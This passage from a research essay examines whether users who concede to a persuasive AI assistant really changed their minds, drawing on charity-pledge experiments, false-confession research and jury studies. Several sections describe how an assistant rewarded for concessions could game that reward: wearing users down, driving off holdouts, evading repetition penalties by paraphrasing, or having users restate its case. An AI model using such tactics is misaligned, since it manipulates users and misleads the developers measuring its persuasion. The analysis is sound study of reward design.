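A change in which users remain can also be mistaken for a change in the quality of the arguments. Suppose half of users have a 20% chance of changing their minds in each turn, the other half have none, and users leave only when they change their minds. The average chance among those remaining falls from 10% in the first turn to just under 5% in the sixth because many of the persuadable users have left, even though the arguments are just as good. Epidemiologists call this depletion of susceptibles. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, use made-up cancer trials to show that it can distort comparisons even when researchers assign treatments at random. The two groups start out alike, but the treatment affects who is left in each, so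 comparing their event rates later means comparing groups that are no longer alike.

### What to do about people who leave

Excluding users who left without conceding, on the grounds that their conversations are incomplete, rewards an assistant for driving users away. In the model, this exclusion raises the six-turn score from 42% to 53%. A ruder assistant might drive away 15% of the remaining users each turn instead of 5%, but be otherwise the same. Only 34% of all its users concede within six turns, but its score is 66% when those who left are excluded, because they no longer count against it.

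A subtler version of this mistake is to keep the leavers in the data until they go, then assume they would have conceded at the same rate as those who stayed, which gives 48%. *Methodological biases in observational hospital studies of COVID-19 treatment effectiveness* (Martinuka, Hazard and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the error can be, using the records of 478 patients with COVID-19 at a hospital in Barcelona. Treating patients who went home or moved to another facility as if they still ran the same risk of dying in the hospital put the estimated chance of an in-hospital death at 55.3%. Counting both kinds of departure as separate outcomes lowered the estimate to 38.1%.

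Keeping everyone who started the conversation in the denominator corrects a concession-based score for people who leave, but it doesn't show what those people believe.

### What random assignment would settle

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by assigning conversation length themselves. They could randomly give each user a limit of three or six turns, then collect private ratings from everyone, including those who left early, at the same time after the start. They should compare the groups by assigned limit, not by how many turns people used. The difference in ratings would show the longer limit's effect on beliefs, and the difference in concessions would show its effect on the score. If the model's numbers were right, the longer limit would raise the score by 17 points and the share of users who had really changed their minds by one point.

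Researchers can assign conversation length in an experiment. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, built Slack chatbots that held conversations of 0, 3, 5 or 7 turns, but they studied conversation quality rather than changes in belief.

At the usual standards (80% power and a 5% significance level), about 120 people per group would be enough to detect the model's difference in concessions, but detecting the difference in true changes would take about 14,000 per group. An experiment of ordinary size would therefore easily detect the misleading effect on concessions but miss the real effect on true changes. A thousand people per group could at least show that the real gain was far below 17 points.

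A random limit on conversation length still mixes the effects of fatigue, extra chances and extra arguments. To separate them, researchers could give some users all the arguments in one message, and give others the same number of turns but use half for small talk. A break halfway through would help isolate fatigue.

Randomising something other than length can also rule out some explanations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to an ordinary AI persuader or to one that wrote at human speed and length. Conversations averaged 6.5 and 6.4 turns respectively, but the ordinary AI moved private ratings by 4.2 points more, so its advantage did not come from keeping people talking for more turns. Long conversations are not always unpleasant, either. Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with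 Conversational AI* (2025) averaged seven turns, although they needed only two to earn their fee.

### Caps, discounts and repetition penalties

The simplest remedy is a turn cap. In the model, capping conversations at three turns instead of six keeps 15.9 of the 17.2 points of true change and prevents more than half of the exit concessions.

The turn cap works for the quick pitch because the good arguments come first. Some honest explanations take longer to become convincing. To show why a house that cools overnight loses less heat in total, an assistant might have to cover heat loss, the boiler, the stone walls and the January bill before connecting them in a fifth turn. Suppose $g$ is zero for four turns and 0.40 in the fifth, with $e$ and $q$ as before. Over five turns, this explanation changes the minds of 26% of users, more than the quick pitch ever does. Under a three-turn cap it changes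 none, and the 11% of users who concede by then do so only to end the conversation. A cap on turns also doesn't stop the assistant from sending three very long messages.

In the juror models, the effect of a cap on conversation length depends on whether the two sides want the same thing. In an earlier draft of the juror paper, Bognar, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Smith (2008) found that when jurors have common interests, the longest possible conversation is the most efficient. Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues also report in the 2017 version that any fixed cut-off makes unbiased, equally patient jurors worse off. When interests conflict, deadlines that force an early agreement generally help. A cap is therefore useful when an assistant is trying to win but hinders one that is trying to explain, and a developer may not know in advance which kind the training will produce.

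Discounting makes a concession worth less the later it comes. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng et al., 2026) uses a discount factor and a fixed limit of ten turns in training a persuader. Discount factors are common in reinforcement learning, and this one was not meant to prevent exit concessions. Discounting would do little to prevent them, because a discounted concession is still worth more than the zero that comes from stopping. The assistant would keep going, and would also have a reason to apply pressure sooner.

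A discount can also rank an assistant that changes fewer minds above one that changes more. Suppose each turn's delay cuts the value of a concession by 20%, and both approaches run for five turns. The quick pitch then scores 0.27 per conversation and the slow explanation 0.25, even though the slow explanation changes 26 minds in 100, compared with 17 for the quick pitch.

Subtracting a fixed penalty for every turn, by contrast, can make stopping the better choice. But in the model, the chance of a concession never falls below 8.5% in any turn, so a penalty smaller than 0.085 would never stop the assistant. Even 0.10 would fail if the conversation could run to seven turns or more, because an assistant trained to look ahead would accept small expected losses in turns two to four to reach the later turns, when users are tired and concede more easily. With a limit of ten turns, a penalty of 0.115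 would make the assistant stop after turn one and still leave the slow explanation just worth giving. But at 0.11 the assistant would still wear users down, and at 0.13 neither the quick pitch nor the slow explanation would be worth starting. To find the right penalty, a developer would already have to know how fast users tire and how often the arguments work.

A repetition penalty targets the kind of persistence that people find most irritating. *PersuaRL* (2026) trains a system for persuasive conversations about insurance and lowers the reward when a reply shares too many words with the system's previous one. The penalty is meant to encourage variety, and it would be easy to get around if it were used to stop an assistant from wearing people down. The assistant could paraphrase, or alternate between two arguments so that consecutive replies differed. It could also produce a new weak argument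 every time, which may tire the user more than repetition would, since each new point seems to need an answer. The penalty could also discourage useful repetition, because a user who asks the assistant to explain the same thing again needs some of the same words.

All these remedies keep the reward for a concession and change how the assistant can earn it. A developer could instead reward changes in belief, as *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) does with a simulated user. The rewards for each turn's change add up to half the difference between the user's final and initial belief, however many turns the conversation takes. A turn that didn't change the user's belief would then earn nothing, but the developer couldn't measure real users' beliefs as directly.

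## Experiments on saying yes and what people do afterwards

Researchers can't directly observe what a user believes, but they can often check whether someone who said yes acted on it. Most of these experiments involve one person asking another to give money to charity, because payments are easy to count. They are limited as evidence of belief because agreeing to a request differs from agreeing with a claim. A person can think a charity does excellent work and still keep their money. A broken promise therefore shows that someone's words were a poor guide to what they were willing to do, but not that they disbelieved anything.

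### Paying to avoid the question

In a dictator game, an experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, some money to divide with an anonymous stranger, who has to accept the split. Dictators typically give the stranger 20 to 30%, although nobody can reward or punish them. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) suspected that some dictators gave only because the stranger would know there had been money to share.

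In an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, 40 participants, called dictators, were each asked to divide $10 with a stranger. Before telling the strangers anything, the experimenters offered each dictator $9 to leave the game. The stranger would then get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. Eleven of the 40 took the $9, although a selfish dictator could have made more by keeping all $10, and a kinder one could have kept $9 and given the stranger $1. Taking the offer didn't get them out of the room any sooner, so impatience can't explain their choice.

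A second study repeated the game with 21 new dictators, and nine left. Another 24 played a private version, in which any gift came with a note that thanked the stranger for their time and didn't mention a game. Only one of these dictators left. If people had left because they disliked making the decision, or because they thought the experimenter wanted them to, they should have left the private game about as often. The groups were small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Across the two standard games, 17 of the 43 dictators who had decided to give something cancelled the gift when they could do so without the stranger knowing.

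Dana and colleagues describe such a person with a formula adapted from work on tipping taxi drivers:

$$U = X - m - a\,|\mu - m|$$

Here $X$ is the money available, $m$ is the gift, $\mu$ is what the dictator thinks the stranger expects, and $a$ is how much the dictator minds falling short of it. If $10 is available, the dictator thinks the stranger expects $5, and $a$ is 0.5, giving nothing is worth 10 − 2.50, or 7.50, and giving $5 is worth 5. Leaving quietly is worth 9, because the stranger doesn't know about the game and so doesn't expect any money.

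People can quietly avoid a choice only before the other person knows about it. A 1973 experiment by Samuel Gaertner illustrates this. A caller whose accent suggested that he was Black phoned white liberals and conservatives, said he had misdialled with his last dime, and asked them to call him a tow truck. Liberals who heard the request were more likely than conservatives to help, but liberals were also more likely to hang up before he could make it. A user in the sixth exchange of an argument can still close the window, but it is too late to leave quietly because the assistant has already made its request.

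DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, applied the same idea to door-to-door fundraising. Between April and October 2008, their fundraisers visited 7,668 households in towns around Chicago, collecting for either a popular local children's hospital or a little-known hurricane research centre in another state. Of these households, 3,166 had no warning. Another 3,432 found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. The remaining 1,070 got a flyer with a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

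Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. That share fell by about a tenth with the plain flyer and by nearly a quarter with the tick box, although people who enjoy giving should respond to a warning by making sure they are in. The plain flyer did not change the share who gave, but the tick box cut it by 28% for the hospital, from a base of 7%, and by 40% for the research centre, from a base of 5%. Almost all of the fall was in gifts of $10 or less. Only one household gave by post or online, though both options were open to anyone who wanted to give but disliked talking on the doorstep.

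To put a dollar value on this, the researchers needed to know how much effort people will make to be at home. They sent out surveyors offering $0, $5 or $10 for five or ten minutes of questions, and recorded how the offer changed the number of people who answered the door. They estimated from the two experiments that saying no to the hospital cost a person the equivalent of $3.75, and saying no to the research centre $1.44. They also estimated that half of those who gave would have preferred never to meet the fundraiser.

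Their model assumes that the discomfort is greatest for someone who gives nothing and falls steadily to zero at a gift of $10. Each dollar given to the hospital relieves about 37 cents' worth of discomfort. That relief alone isn't enough to make anyone give a dollar, so the pressure mostly works on people who already have some sympathy for the cause. Conceding a point in a chat costs no money, so even a much smaller discomfort might produce a concession.

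The evidence on giving is less solid than the evidence on opening the door. In the raw figures, households whose flyer had a tick box gave to the hospital more often than households without a flyer (7.9% against 6.8%). The tick box appears to reduce giving only after adjusting for fundraiser, date and neighbourhood. The adjustment is reasonable because the researchers didn't run every version on every date. The adjusted fall is statistically significant for the two charities together, but not for the hospital alone. A flyer might also have reduced giving by making a charity look second-rate, although that should have reduced large gifts as well as small ones.

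The tick box seemed to matter less in the autumn, when the financial crisis was at its height. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that people found it easier to refuse at the door because they could say "sorry, times are tough", though there were too few visits to be sure. "I have to go" may be a similarly convenient excuse in a chat.

In an article for Oxford University Press (2012), the three economists guessed that their results would also apply to phone appeals and charity banquets, but less well to letters. A chat with software falls somewhere between a letter and a visit at the door, because the software replies but no person is standing there.

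### A yes that can be taken back

Someone who has already heard the request can still say yes and not follow through. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2016), in *Time-Inconsistent Charitable Giving*, asked 692 students at the University of California, San Diego, to give $5 to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor households. Everyone had to attend two sessions a week apart. One group decided and paid in the first week. A second made a binding decision in the first week but paid in the second. A third could only pledge, by ticking an answer that ended "Ask me again next week and I will make my final decision." A fourth could either pledge or pay at once.

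| Choice in week 1 | Said yes in week 1 | Gave in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pay now or refuse | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Commit to pay in week 2, or refuse | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| Pledge or refuse | 65.5% | 34.8% |
| Pledge, pay now or refuse | 69.5% | 35.4% |

(In the two pledge groups, the last column covers students who didn't receive a thank-you note.)

More than twice as many students agreed to donate when they could change their minds later as when they had to pay at once, but the share who actually gave was only about four percentage points higher. Counting pledges would therefore have overstated the increase in donors.

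The researchers explain the pattern as a way of putting off an awkward moment. Let $n$ be the discomfort of saying no, $\ell$ the extra discomfort of going back on a pledge, and $\delta$ the weight a person gives this week to something that happens next week. A student with no intention of giving will pledge anyway if

$$\delta\,(n + \ell) < n.$$

Suppose $n$, the discomfort of refusing, is 10 and $\delta$, the weekly discount factor, is 0.9. If breaking the pledge adds 1 unit of discomfort, next week's refusal feels like 9.9 today and the student pledges. If it adds 2, next week's refusal feels like 10.8 and the student refuses at once. Few people discount a week by as much as 10%. With a more ordinary discount, even slight guilt about breaking a pledge would make it better to refuse honestly at the start, so the model explains the pledges only if students felt almost no guilt. The wording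 of the pledge may have kept guilt low, since it openly promised another chance to decide. A user who concedes to an assistant is rarely asked later whether they meant it, so a refusal they put off is usually never made.

Among the students who could either pledge or pay at once, the keenest paid, leaving the less keen to pledge. Of the 24 who pledged and got no further message, 17 went back on it, compared with 15 of 32 in the group that could only pledge. With so few people, the difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but it suggests that a vague yes is weaker evidence that someone will follow through when they could have given a firm one.

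In *Promises Undone*, Fosgaard and Soetevent (2018) tested pledges outside the laboratory, during the Danish Refugee Council's door-to-door collection in Copenhagen in November 2016. Danes were using less and less cash, so people could tell a volunteer that they would pay later by phone. In the records the researchers analysed, someone was home at 3,197 households, 2,409 of these gave or promised something, and 327 of those promised to pay later. Only between 94 and 116 of the 327 paid, so about two-thirds of the promised gifts never arrived. The number is a range because the researchers couldn't match some payments to a promise.

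Some volunteers just accepted the promise. Others asked how much the person meant to give, and a third group also wrote the amount on a flyer, signed it and handed it over. The share of promises kept was 23% in the first group, 29% in the second and 36% in the third, but even the difference between 23% and 36% could be due to chance (p = 0.084). The average amount received from people who had put off paying didn't differ significantly between the three groups.

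The firmer pledge had a clearer effect on what people said. Those who named a sum promised an average of 57 kroner when the volunteer wrote it down and 85 when the volunteer only asked, and the written promises were closer to what people then paid. Nearly half refused to name any sum. An assistant that asked a conceding user what they now planned to do about the heating would probably get fewer concessions, but those concessions might better predict what users do.

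The volunteers had only brief instructions, and many didn't follow them. Fosgaard and Soetevent dropped 3,007 of 9,980 records under rules fixed in advance. Even in the remaining records, 32% of people at home refused the volunteers who asked for no pledge, compared with 16% and 22% for the other two groups. This difference is odd because all the volunteers were supposed to say the same things up to that point. The finding that most promises went unpaid doesn't depend on comparing the groups.

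### Promises made in a chat

Of these experiments, the closest to a conversation with an assistant took place entirely in typed messages. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired online workers and randomly assigned one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of their earnings to Save the Children. Each pair had to complete at least ten turns and was encouraged to continue until they agreed. Immediately afterwards, each person privately entered the amount they wanted to donate. The 1,017 dialogues have since been used to train AI persuaders.

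For 300 of the dialogues, the researchers also recorded whether the persuadee had agreed to donate and how much they had mentioned. Among those who had agreed, 88 gave nothing, 22 gave less than they had said and 7 gave more. The paper states that 236 persuadees had agreed, which would mean that 37% of them gave nothing. But it gives that share as 43%, and the shares who gave less and more as 11% and 3%, which imply a total of about 205.

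The set-up gave people a reason to make an exit concession. A persuadee who still refused after the ten turns could expect more persuasion, while one who agreed could finish the task and collect the money. But every pair had the same minimum number of turns, so the data can't show whether a shorter chat would have produced fewer empty promises.

Wang and colleagues had given everyone a personality questionnaire, and they found that more agreeable persuadees tended to keep their word more often. The result wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers warn against making much of it. In the full set of dialogues, agreeable people were also clearly more likely to donate, so perhaps they meant yes more often. Some may also have thought it rude to break a promise, even one that their partner would never check. The tendency is the opposite of what one might expect if courtesy were the main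 cause of empty promises, but courtesy could still lead less agreeable people to make some.

In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) used language models to label every message in the 1,017 dialogues. Overall, 53.6% of persuadees donated. When the persuader had tried to make them feel guilty, only 32.7% did, compared with 56.0% in the other dialogues. Persuaders may have turned to guilt because the other person was already reluctant, so guilt may not have lowered the donation rate. The three models' guilt labels also differed. One model found guilt in 104 dialogues and the others in about 35 each, but only 16 dialogues were labelled by all three.

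Persuadees who donated averaged 1.24 on a scale of interest from 0 to 2, compared with 1.09 for those who gave nothing. Given a random donor and a random non-donor, a statistical model that combined interest and positive tone with guilt and offers to match a gift could identify the donor 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. What people said therefore only weakly predicted what they would do a few minutes later.

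Petrova and colleagues add that neither tone nor interest had a clear linear relationship with the amount donated. I wouldn't rely on that finding, because they report an average donation of $2.17, whereas the original paper reports 35 cents, and participants in that study couldn't give more than their pay for the task.

### Forgetting and second thoughts

People who make a promise sincerely may still forget to keep it, and the Copenhagen results can't rule this out. Of the 361 phone payments that the researchers analysed, all but five arrived on the day of the collection. This could be because sincere people paid at once and everyone else had agreed only to get rid of the volunteer, or because people who didn't pay at once forgot. The signed flyer might have worked by making a promise harder to break, or just by reminding people to pay.

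Forgetting explains much less in the San Diego and online experiments. In San Diego, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia reminded students of their pledge before asking them to confirm it, as they explain in a later paper, *The Pledging Puzzle* (2019). The online workers saw the donation box as soon as they finished chatting.

Second thoughts are harder to exclude. A persuadee could sincerely agree to donate and then, alone with the box and a very small wage, decide against it. The dialogues don't distinguish that person from one who never meant it. A second San Diego experiment helps somewhat because it asked the same people about giving now and giving later. About 37% gave different answers, and 62% of those would give later but not now. Most of this last group (65%) also preferred not to be bound by their decision. Someone who fully expected to follow through would have little reason to keep a way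 out, so many of them seem to have expected to back out. The other 38% of the inconsistent students refused to give later but agreed to give now, so people don't always become less generous when they waver.

Keeping a promise doesn't prove that it was sincere either. The San Diego researchers sent some students an email thanking them for their pledge. Among students who could have paid at once but had pledged instead, 71% backed out without the email and 48% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. In Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's follow-up questions, the students who got the email scored higher on a combined measure of feeling pressured and regretting their decision, but they didn't like the charity any better. The email seems to have made people act on their pledge without making them more enthusiastic about it. If the user in the heating conversation switches the boiler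 off that night, it may be because they believe the assistant or just because they feel bound by what they said.

### Coming to believe what one has said

People can come to believe what they have said, as Janis and King's participants partly did, so the gap between words and beliefs isn't always fixed. The classic evidence is an experiment that Festinger and Carlsmith published in 1959. Students spent an hour on deliberately dull tasks, such as turning pegs in a board. The experimenter then offered some of them $1, and others $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. Later, in a seemingly unrelated interview, the students rated the tasks from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who hadn't had to tell anyone anything, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1. Psychologists call this set-up induced compliance. Festinger's explanation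 was that students paid $20 knew why they had lied, while those paid $1 had no good excuse and relieved their discomfort by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad.

This suggests that the two kinds of empty concession in the heating conversation might affect the user's later beliefs differently. A user who says "you're right" because dinner is on the table has a strong reason for saying it and should keep their original view. One who says it out of vague courtesy has a weaker reason, like the one-dollar payment, and may drift towards the assistant's view.

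A second line of research suggests that saying something can change what people believe even without discomfort. In "Saying Is Believing" (1978), Tory Higgins and William Rholes had people read about a man and then describe him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. The writers slanted their descriptions to suit the reader, and their own memories and impressions of the man later shifted the same way. People who knew the reader's opinion but wrote nothing showed no such shift. Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and colleagues reported in 2008 that the effect on memory was stronger when writers wanted to reach a shared view with the reader than when they were being polite or earning a reward. If the same is true of arguments, concessions made out of politeness or to end a conversation are among the less likely to turn into beliefs.

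The largest test of Festinger's explanation did not support it. Vaidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the same experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. They used a later version of the method, in which people write an essay against their own opinion, and varied how free people felt to refuse instead of how much they were paid. Festinger's explanation predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their minds more, because they have less of an excuse for writing the essay. But attitudes were about the same whether or not the experimenters had stressed that writing it was a choice.

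However, both groups ended up closer to the position they had argued for than people who had written an essay on a neutral subject. Something about writing the essay had this effect, even if it wasn't the lack of an excuse. They may have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments, which fits Kelman's view that agreement lasts when people supply their own reasons, or they may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear.

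Writing an essay takes much more thought than saying "I guess you're right", so such a short concession should have a much weaker effect, if any. An assistant rewarded for changing private ratings could strengthen the effect by asking users to explain its case in their own words, which might move their ratings towards its view whether or not that view was correct.

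## Fatigue and long pressure in interrogations, juries and interviews

In the donation experiments, researchers could check whether people who said yes to a charity followed through, but the yes itself was neither true nor false. Confessions to crimes can be checked for truth, sometimes conclusively, using DNA or a jail record. Jurors and witnesses also give in on the record, and researchers have occasionally asked jurors in private what they thought. These settings provide good evidence that people under pressure say things they don't believe, but much weaker evidence that tiredness is the reason.

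### Two kinds of false confession

In 1985 the psychologists Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman sorted false confessions into three types. Some are voluntary, as when a person comes forward to protect a relative. In compliant confessions, suspects who know they are innocent confess to escape the situation, avoid a harsher punishment or gain something they want. In internalised confessions, suspects come to believe they may have committed the crime.

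*Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a research review by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025), uses the Central Park jogger case as an example of compliance. In 1989 New York police questioned a group of teenagers for hours about a rape. Five confessed, four of them on video, and retracted their confessions almost at once, but juries convicted them all. In 2002 a serial rapist said he had attacked the woman alone, and his DNA matched. Drizin and Leo (2004), in *The Problem of False Confessions in the Post-DNA World*, report that several of the boys said police had promised to release them if they confessed. The police denied using coercion, but if the boys' account is right, confessing looked like the quickest way to get home.

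In 1973, 18-year-old Peter Reilly found his mother dying. Police questioned him for hours and told him he had failed a lie-detector test, which they said could not be wrong. Reilly said the test was giving him doubts. Hours later he said, "it really looks like I did it", and he eventually described cutting her throat, although he had not killed her.

A compliant confession is an exit concession with far more at stake, and a private rating of belief would show that the suspect didn't believe the confession. In Reilly's case, a private rating that evening would have shown a large change in belief, but it wouldn't have shown that he lacked a good reason for the change.

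"Internalised" also has a weaker sense here than it did for Kelman, who used it for adopting a view that fits one's values. Reilly had simply stopped trusting his memory. Such beliefs often fade once the questioning ends, so Richard Ofshe and Richard Leo prefer to call these confessions "persuaded". But Kassin and colleagues describe a Nebraska murder case in which two of the people who had confessed still had vivid memories of the killing when DNA cleared them 20 years later.

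### How long the questioning lasted

Drizin and Leo collected 125 American false confessions from 1971 to 2002. They included a case only if the crime had never happened, the suspect could not physically have committed it, investigators had established the real culprit's guilt, or scientific evidence proved the suspect innocent. Three Chicago suspects had been in jail when the crimes they confessed to took place.

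The length of the interrogation could be established in only 44 cases, partly because police had recorded so few interrogations. Seven lasted less than six hours, 15 lasted six to 12 hours, 17 lasted 12 to 24 hours, and five lasted more than a day. The mean was 16.3 hours and the median was 12. By comparison, more than 90% of ordinary American interrogations take less than two hours.

Several things could exaggerate the contrast. Drizin and Leo warn that lawyers sometimes report the whole time in custody as interrogation, and the figures include any breaks. Four in five of the 125 confessions were to murder, and police presumably interrogate people longer about a murder than about shoplifting, whether or not the suspect is guilty. True confessions to murder would make a fairer comparison. Innocence could also make an interrogation longer, since a guilty suspect may confess in the first hour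 while an innocent one keeps denying the crime.

The collection contains only false confessions, so it can't show how often long interrogations produce them. Suppose, hypothetically, that police conduct 10,000 interrogations, of which 500 are long. Ten end in a false confession, eight after long questioning and two after short. Long interrogations would account for 80% of the false confessions, much as in the real cases, but only 1.6% of long interrogations would have produced one. The rate for short interrogations would be about 0.02%, so length could still matter a great deal. Someone who had only the ten false confessions couldn't calculate either rate.

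No American organisation counts interrogations or false confessions, so no figures exist for either. Proving that a confession was false also depends on luck, such as whether police kept a sample for DNA testing. Drizin and Leo left out dozens of cases in which they thought most neutral observers would have judged the suspect innocent.

Collections of exonerations also over-represent some kinds of false confession. According to *European exonerations* (2026), people who volunteer a false confession may not try to clear their names, because they still want to protect the real culprit. In one survey that Kassin and colleagues cite, 17% of young detainees said they had confessed falsely to police, and about half of those said they had done it to protect someone else. Nobody verified these claims, but they suggest that many false confessors aren't mainly trying to end the interrogation.

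### Relief now, trouble later

A suspect who confesses to murder so that he can sleep gives up years of freedom for a night's rest. *Temporal discounting* (Madon, Guyll and colleagues, 2012) tested whether students would make a much milder trade of this kind. Interviewers asked students about illegal and unethical things they might have done. Depending on the answer, students faced either an immediate consequence or the risk of a later one. According to Iowa State University, the immediate consequence was a long set of repetitive questions. Students changed how often they admitted things to avoid these questions, even though this increased the later risk. A second experiment gave the same result.

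Later studies, summarised in *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* (2025), found that people were more short-sighted in longer interviews, when they were tired, and when the later consequence was distant or vague. In 2017 Madon and colleagues proposed that suspects resist strongly at first and weaken as the effort exhausts them.

The researchers didn't know what the students had done, so they couldn't tell how many of the extra admissions in these interviews were false. Some students may have admitted to real offences they would otherwise have kept quiet about.

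The consequences in the interviews nevertheless resemble those in the heating conversation, where the user had a reason to concede even without being tired.

The 2025 experiments tried to separate this pressure from fatigue. In one group, students got 32 repetitive questions each time they denied something, while those who admitted a lot expected to have to meet a police officer. Each student in a second group got the same repetitive questions at the same points as a student in the first, but couldn't avoid them by changing their answers. A third group answered only the 20 basic questions. The students then worked on anagrams that, unknown to them, had no solution, and the researchers treated giving up sooner as a sign of reduced self-control.

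Across the two experiments, students persisted with impossible anagrams for an average of 8.5 minutes in the first group, 10.0 in the second and 10.9 in the third. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant, so long questioning had no clear effect by itself. The first and second groups differed significantly only when the researchers excluded students who had seen through the cover story. The researchers concluded that pressure and fatigue both contribute, because the averages rose in the order they had predicted. But pressure alone could produce that trend if the first group's average was low and the other two were about the same. Giving up on an impossible anagram after eight minutes is also not clearly a failure of self-control.

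In the second experiment, the researchers had some students try the anagrams before the interview to tire them out. These students didn't admit to significantly more than the others. The researchers suspect that a pointless puzzle tires people less than a decision with consequences. They also had students answer the interview questions again, privately, on a computer. Comparing the two sets of answers could have shown which admissions were insincere, but they left the private answers out of their analysis.

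### A night without sleep

Sleep loss has produced a much clearer effect. Steven Frenda and colleagues (2016) had students do computer tasks over several sessions and warned them that pressing Escape would destroy the study's data. Before the last session, some students slept in the laboratory and others stayed awake there all night. In the morning, the experimenters asked them all to sign a summary of their activities that falsely said they had pressed Escape in an earlier session.

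Half of the sleepless students signed a false confession at the first request, compared with 18% of the rested ones, according to UC Irvine's *sleep deprivation one reason people give false confessions*. When the experimenters asked again and urged them to sign, the totals rose to 68% and 39%. About 36% of the sleepless students who had first refused gave in at the second request, as did about 26% of the rested ones.

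In *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, Krizan and Curran (2024) describe sleep-deprived people as five times more likely to sign a false confession. In Frenda's experiment, the sleepless students' odds of signing were about 4.5 times higher, but their probability of signing was a little under three times as high.

A signature also doesn't show what the student believed. Krizan and Curran explain how sleep loss could lead to either a compliant or an internalised confession. Tired people want the questioning to end, so they may comply, but their attention and memory are also poorer, which could make a false account seem plausible to them. Asking people whether they felt tired may not show how much fatigue affected them, because those who have lost sleep often don't realise how impaired they are.

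### Jurors who disagreed with the verdict

An outnumbered juror can hold out, change their mind or vote with the others while still disagreeing. Waters and Hans (2009) studied this in *A Jury of One*, using questionnaires that 3,497 jurors filled in after serious criminal trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. The jurors returned them in sealed envelopes. One question was what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury", so the answers are close to private ratings.

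Waters and Hans report that over a third of jurors would privately have voted against their jury's decision. That would be at least four people on an average jury of 12, but accounts of the study differ on whether the figure describes individual jurors or juries with at least one dissenter. The figure also doesn't measure how many jurors gave in, because some dissenters held out and prevented a verdict.

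The question was also ambiguous. Waters and Hans acknowledge that jurors may have answered with the view they held before deliberations, or with the verdict they would have liked if they hadn't had to follow the judge's instructions on the law. A juror who thinks the defendant probably did it but accepts that the prosecution hasn't proved it can sincerely vote "not guilty" and still answer "guilty" on the questionnaire.

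Jurors generally felt that they had had enough time to express their views, scoring this 6.4 out of 7 on average, though the average includes the majority as well as the dissenters. About 20% said they began to favour one side only during the jury's discussions, so these discussions seem to have done more than wear people down. Waters and Hans link private dissent to how the jury deliberated, what jurors thought of the evidence and whether they considered the outcome fair. None of the questionnaire items listed for their analysis measured tiredness.

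### Saying yes to the questioner

Some people say yes from the start of questioning. Around 1980 the sociologist Kenneth Liberman described a pattern he called gratuitous concurrence in conversations between Aboriginal and white Australians. The linguist Diana Eades, who has studied its effects in court, defines it as saying yes to a question regardless of whether the speaker agrees or even understands the question. A speaker may do this to seem cooperative, or in the hope that the questions will stop.

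One of Eades's examples comes from a 1995 court hearing in Brisbane. Six police officers faced charges of depriving three Aboriginal boys, aged 12 to 14, of their liberty by driving them to an industrial area at night and leaving them there. The defence argued that the boys had gone willingly. A lawyer suggested to one boy that he had known he didn't have to go with the police, and the boy said no. The lawyer told him not to lie, repeated the suggestion and kept adding "didn't you?" until the boy said "yeh". The magistrate accepted the defence's argument and dismissed the charges.

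In *R v Anunga* (1976), Justice Forster of the Supreme Court of Australia's Northern Territory advised police to ask Aboriginal suspects to explain their right to silence in their own words, phrase by phrase, instead of relying on a yes when asking whether they understood it. A developer could similarly ask users what they now think about heating a house overnight.

Survey researchers call a related problem courtesy bias. In *The Courtesy Bias in South-East Asian Surveys* (1963), Emily Jones described respondents who gave the answers they thought would please the interviewer. A villager might tell a visitor from a health programme that the new clinic is very good, even though their family never uses it.

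In a study in Bangalore, *"Yours Is Better!"* (2012), Nicola Dell and colleagues showed people two versions of a piece of technology and told them that the interviewer had developed one of them. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's version, even when the two were identical, and about five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator. This kind of courtesy doesn't take a long conversation to develop, so a concession in the first exchange may be as insincere as one in the sixth.

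### Does tiredness weaken resistance?

Many accounts of why pressure works rely on the theory of ego depletion, which Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in the late 1990s. According to the theory, self-control draws on a limited supply that effort temporarily uses up. Arguing back takes effort, so a depleted person should be easier to persuade.

Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007) gave students a demanding or an easy task, then presented a case for a policy the students were likely to oppose. Those who had done the demanding task argued back less, especially when the case was weak. Burkley (2008) found that people with depleted self-control were easier to persuade, and that people who had resisted a persuasive message then showed less self-control on another task.

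These studies concern what people thought after reading a message, with no persistent persuader to get rid of. If their explanation is right, a tired user really changes their mind, often because of a bad argument, and a private rating would show it. A user who makes an exit concession still has objections but can't be bothered to type them. Depletion therefore explains badly founded changes of belief better than it explains empty concessions, although people often use it to explain both.

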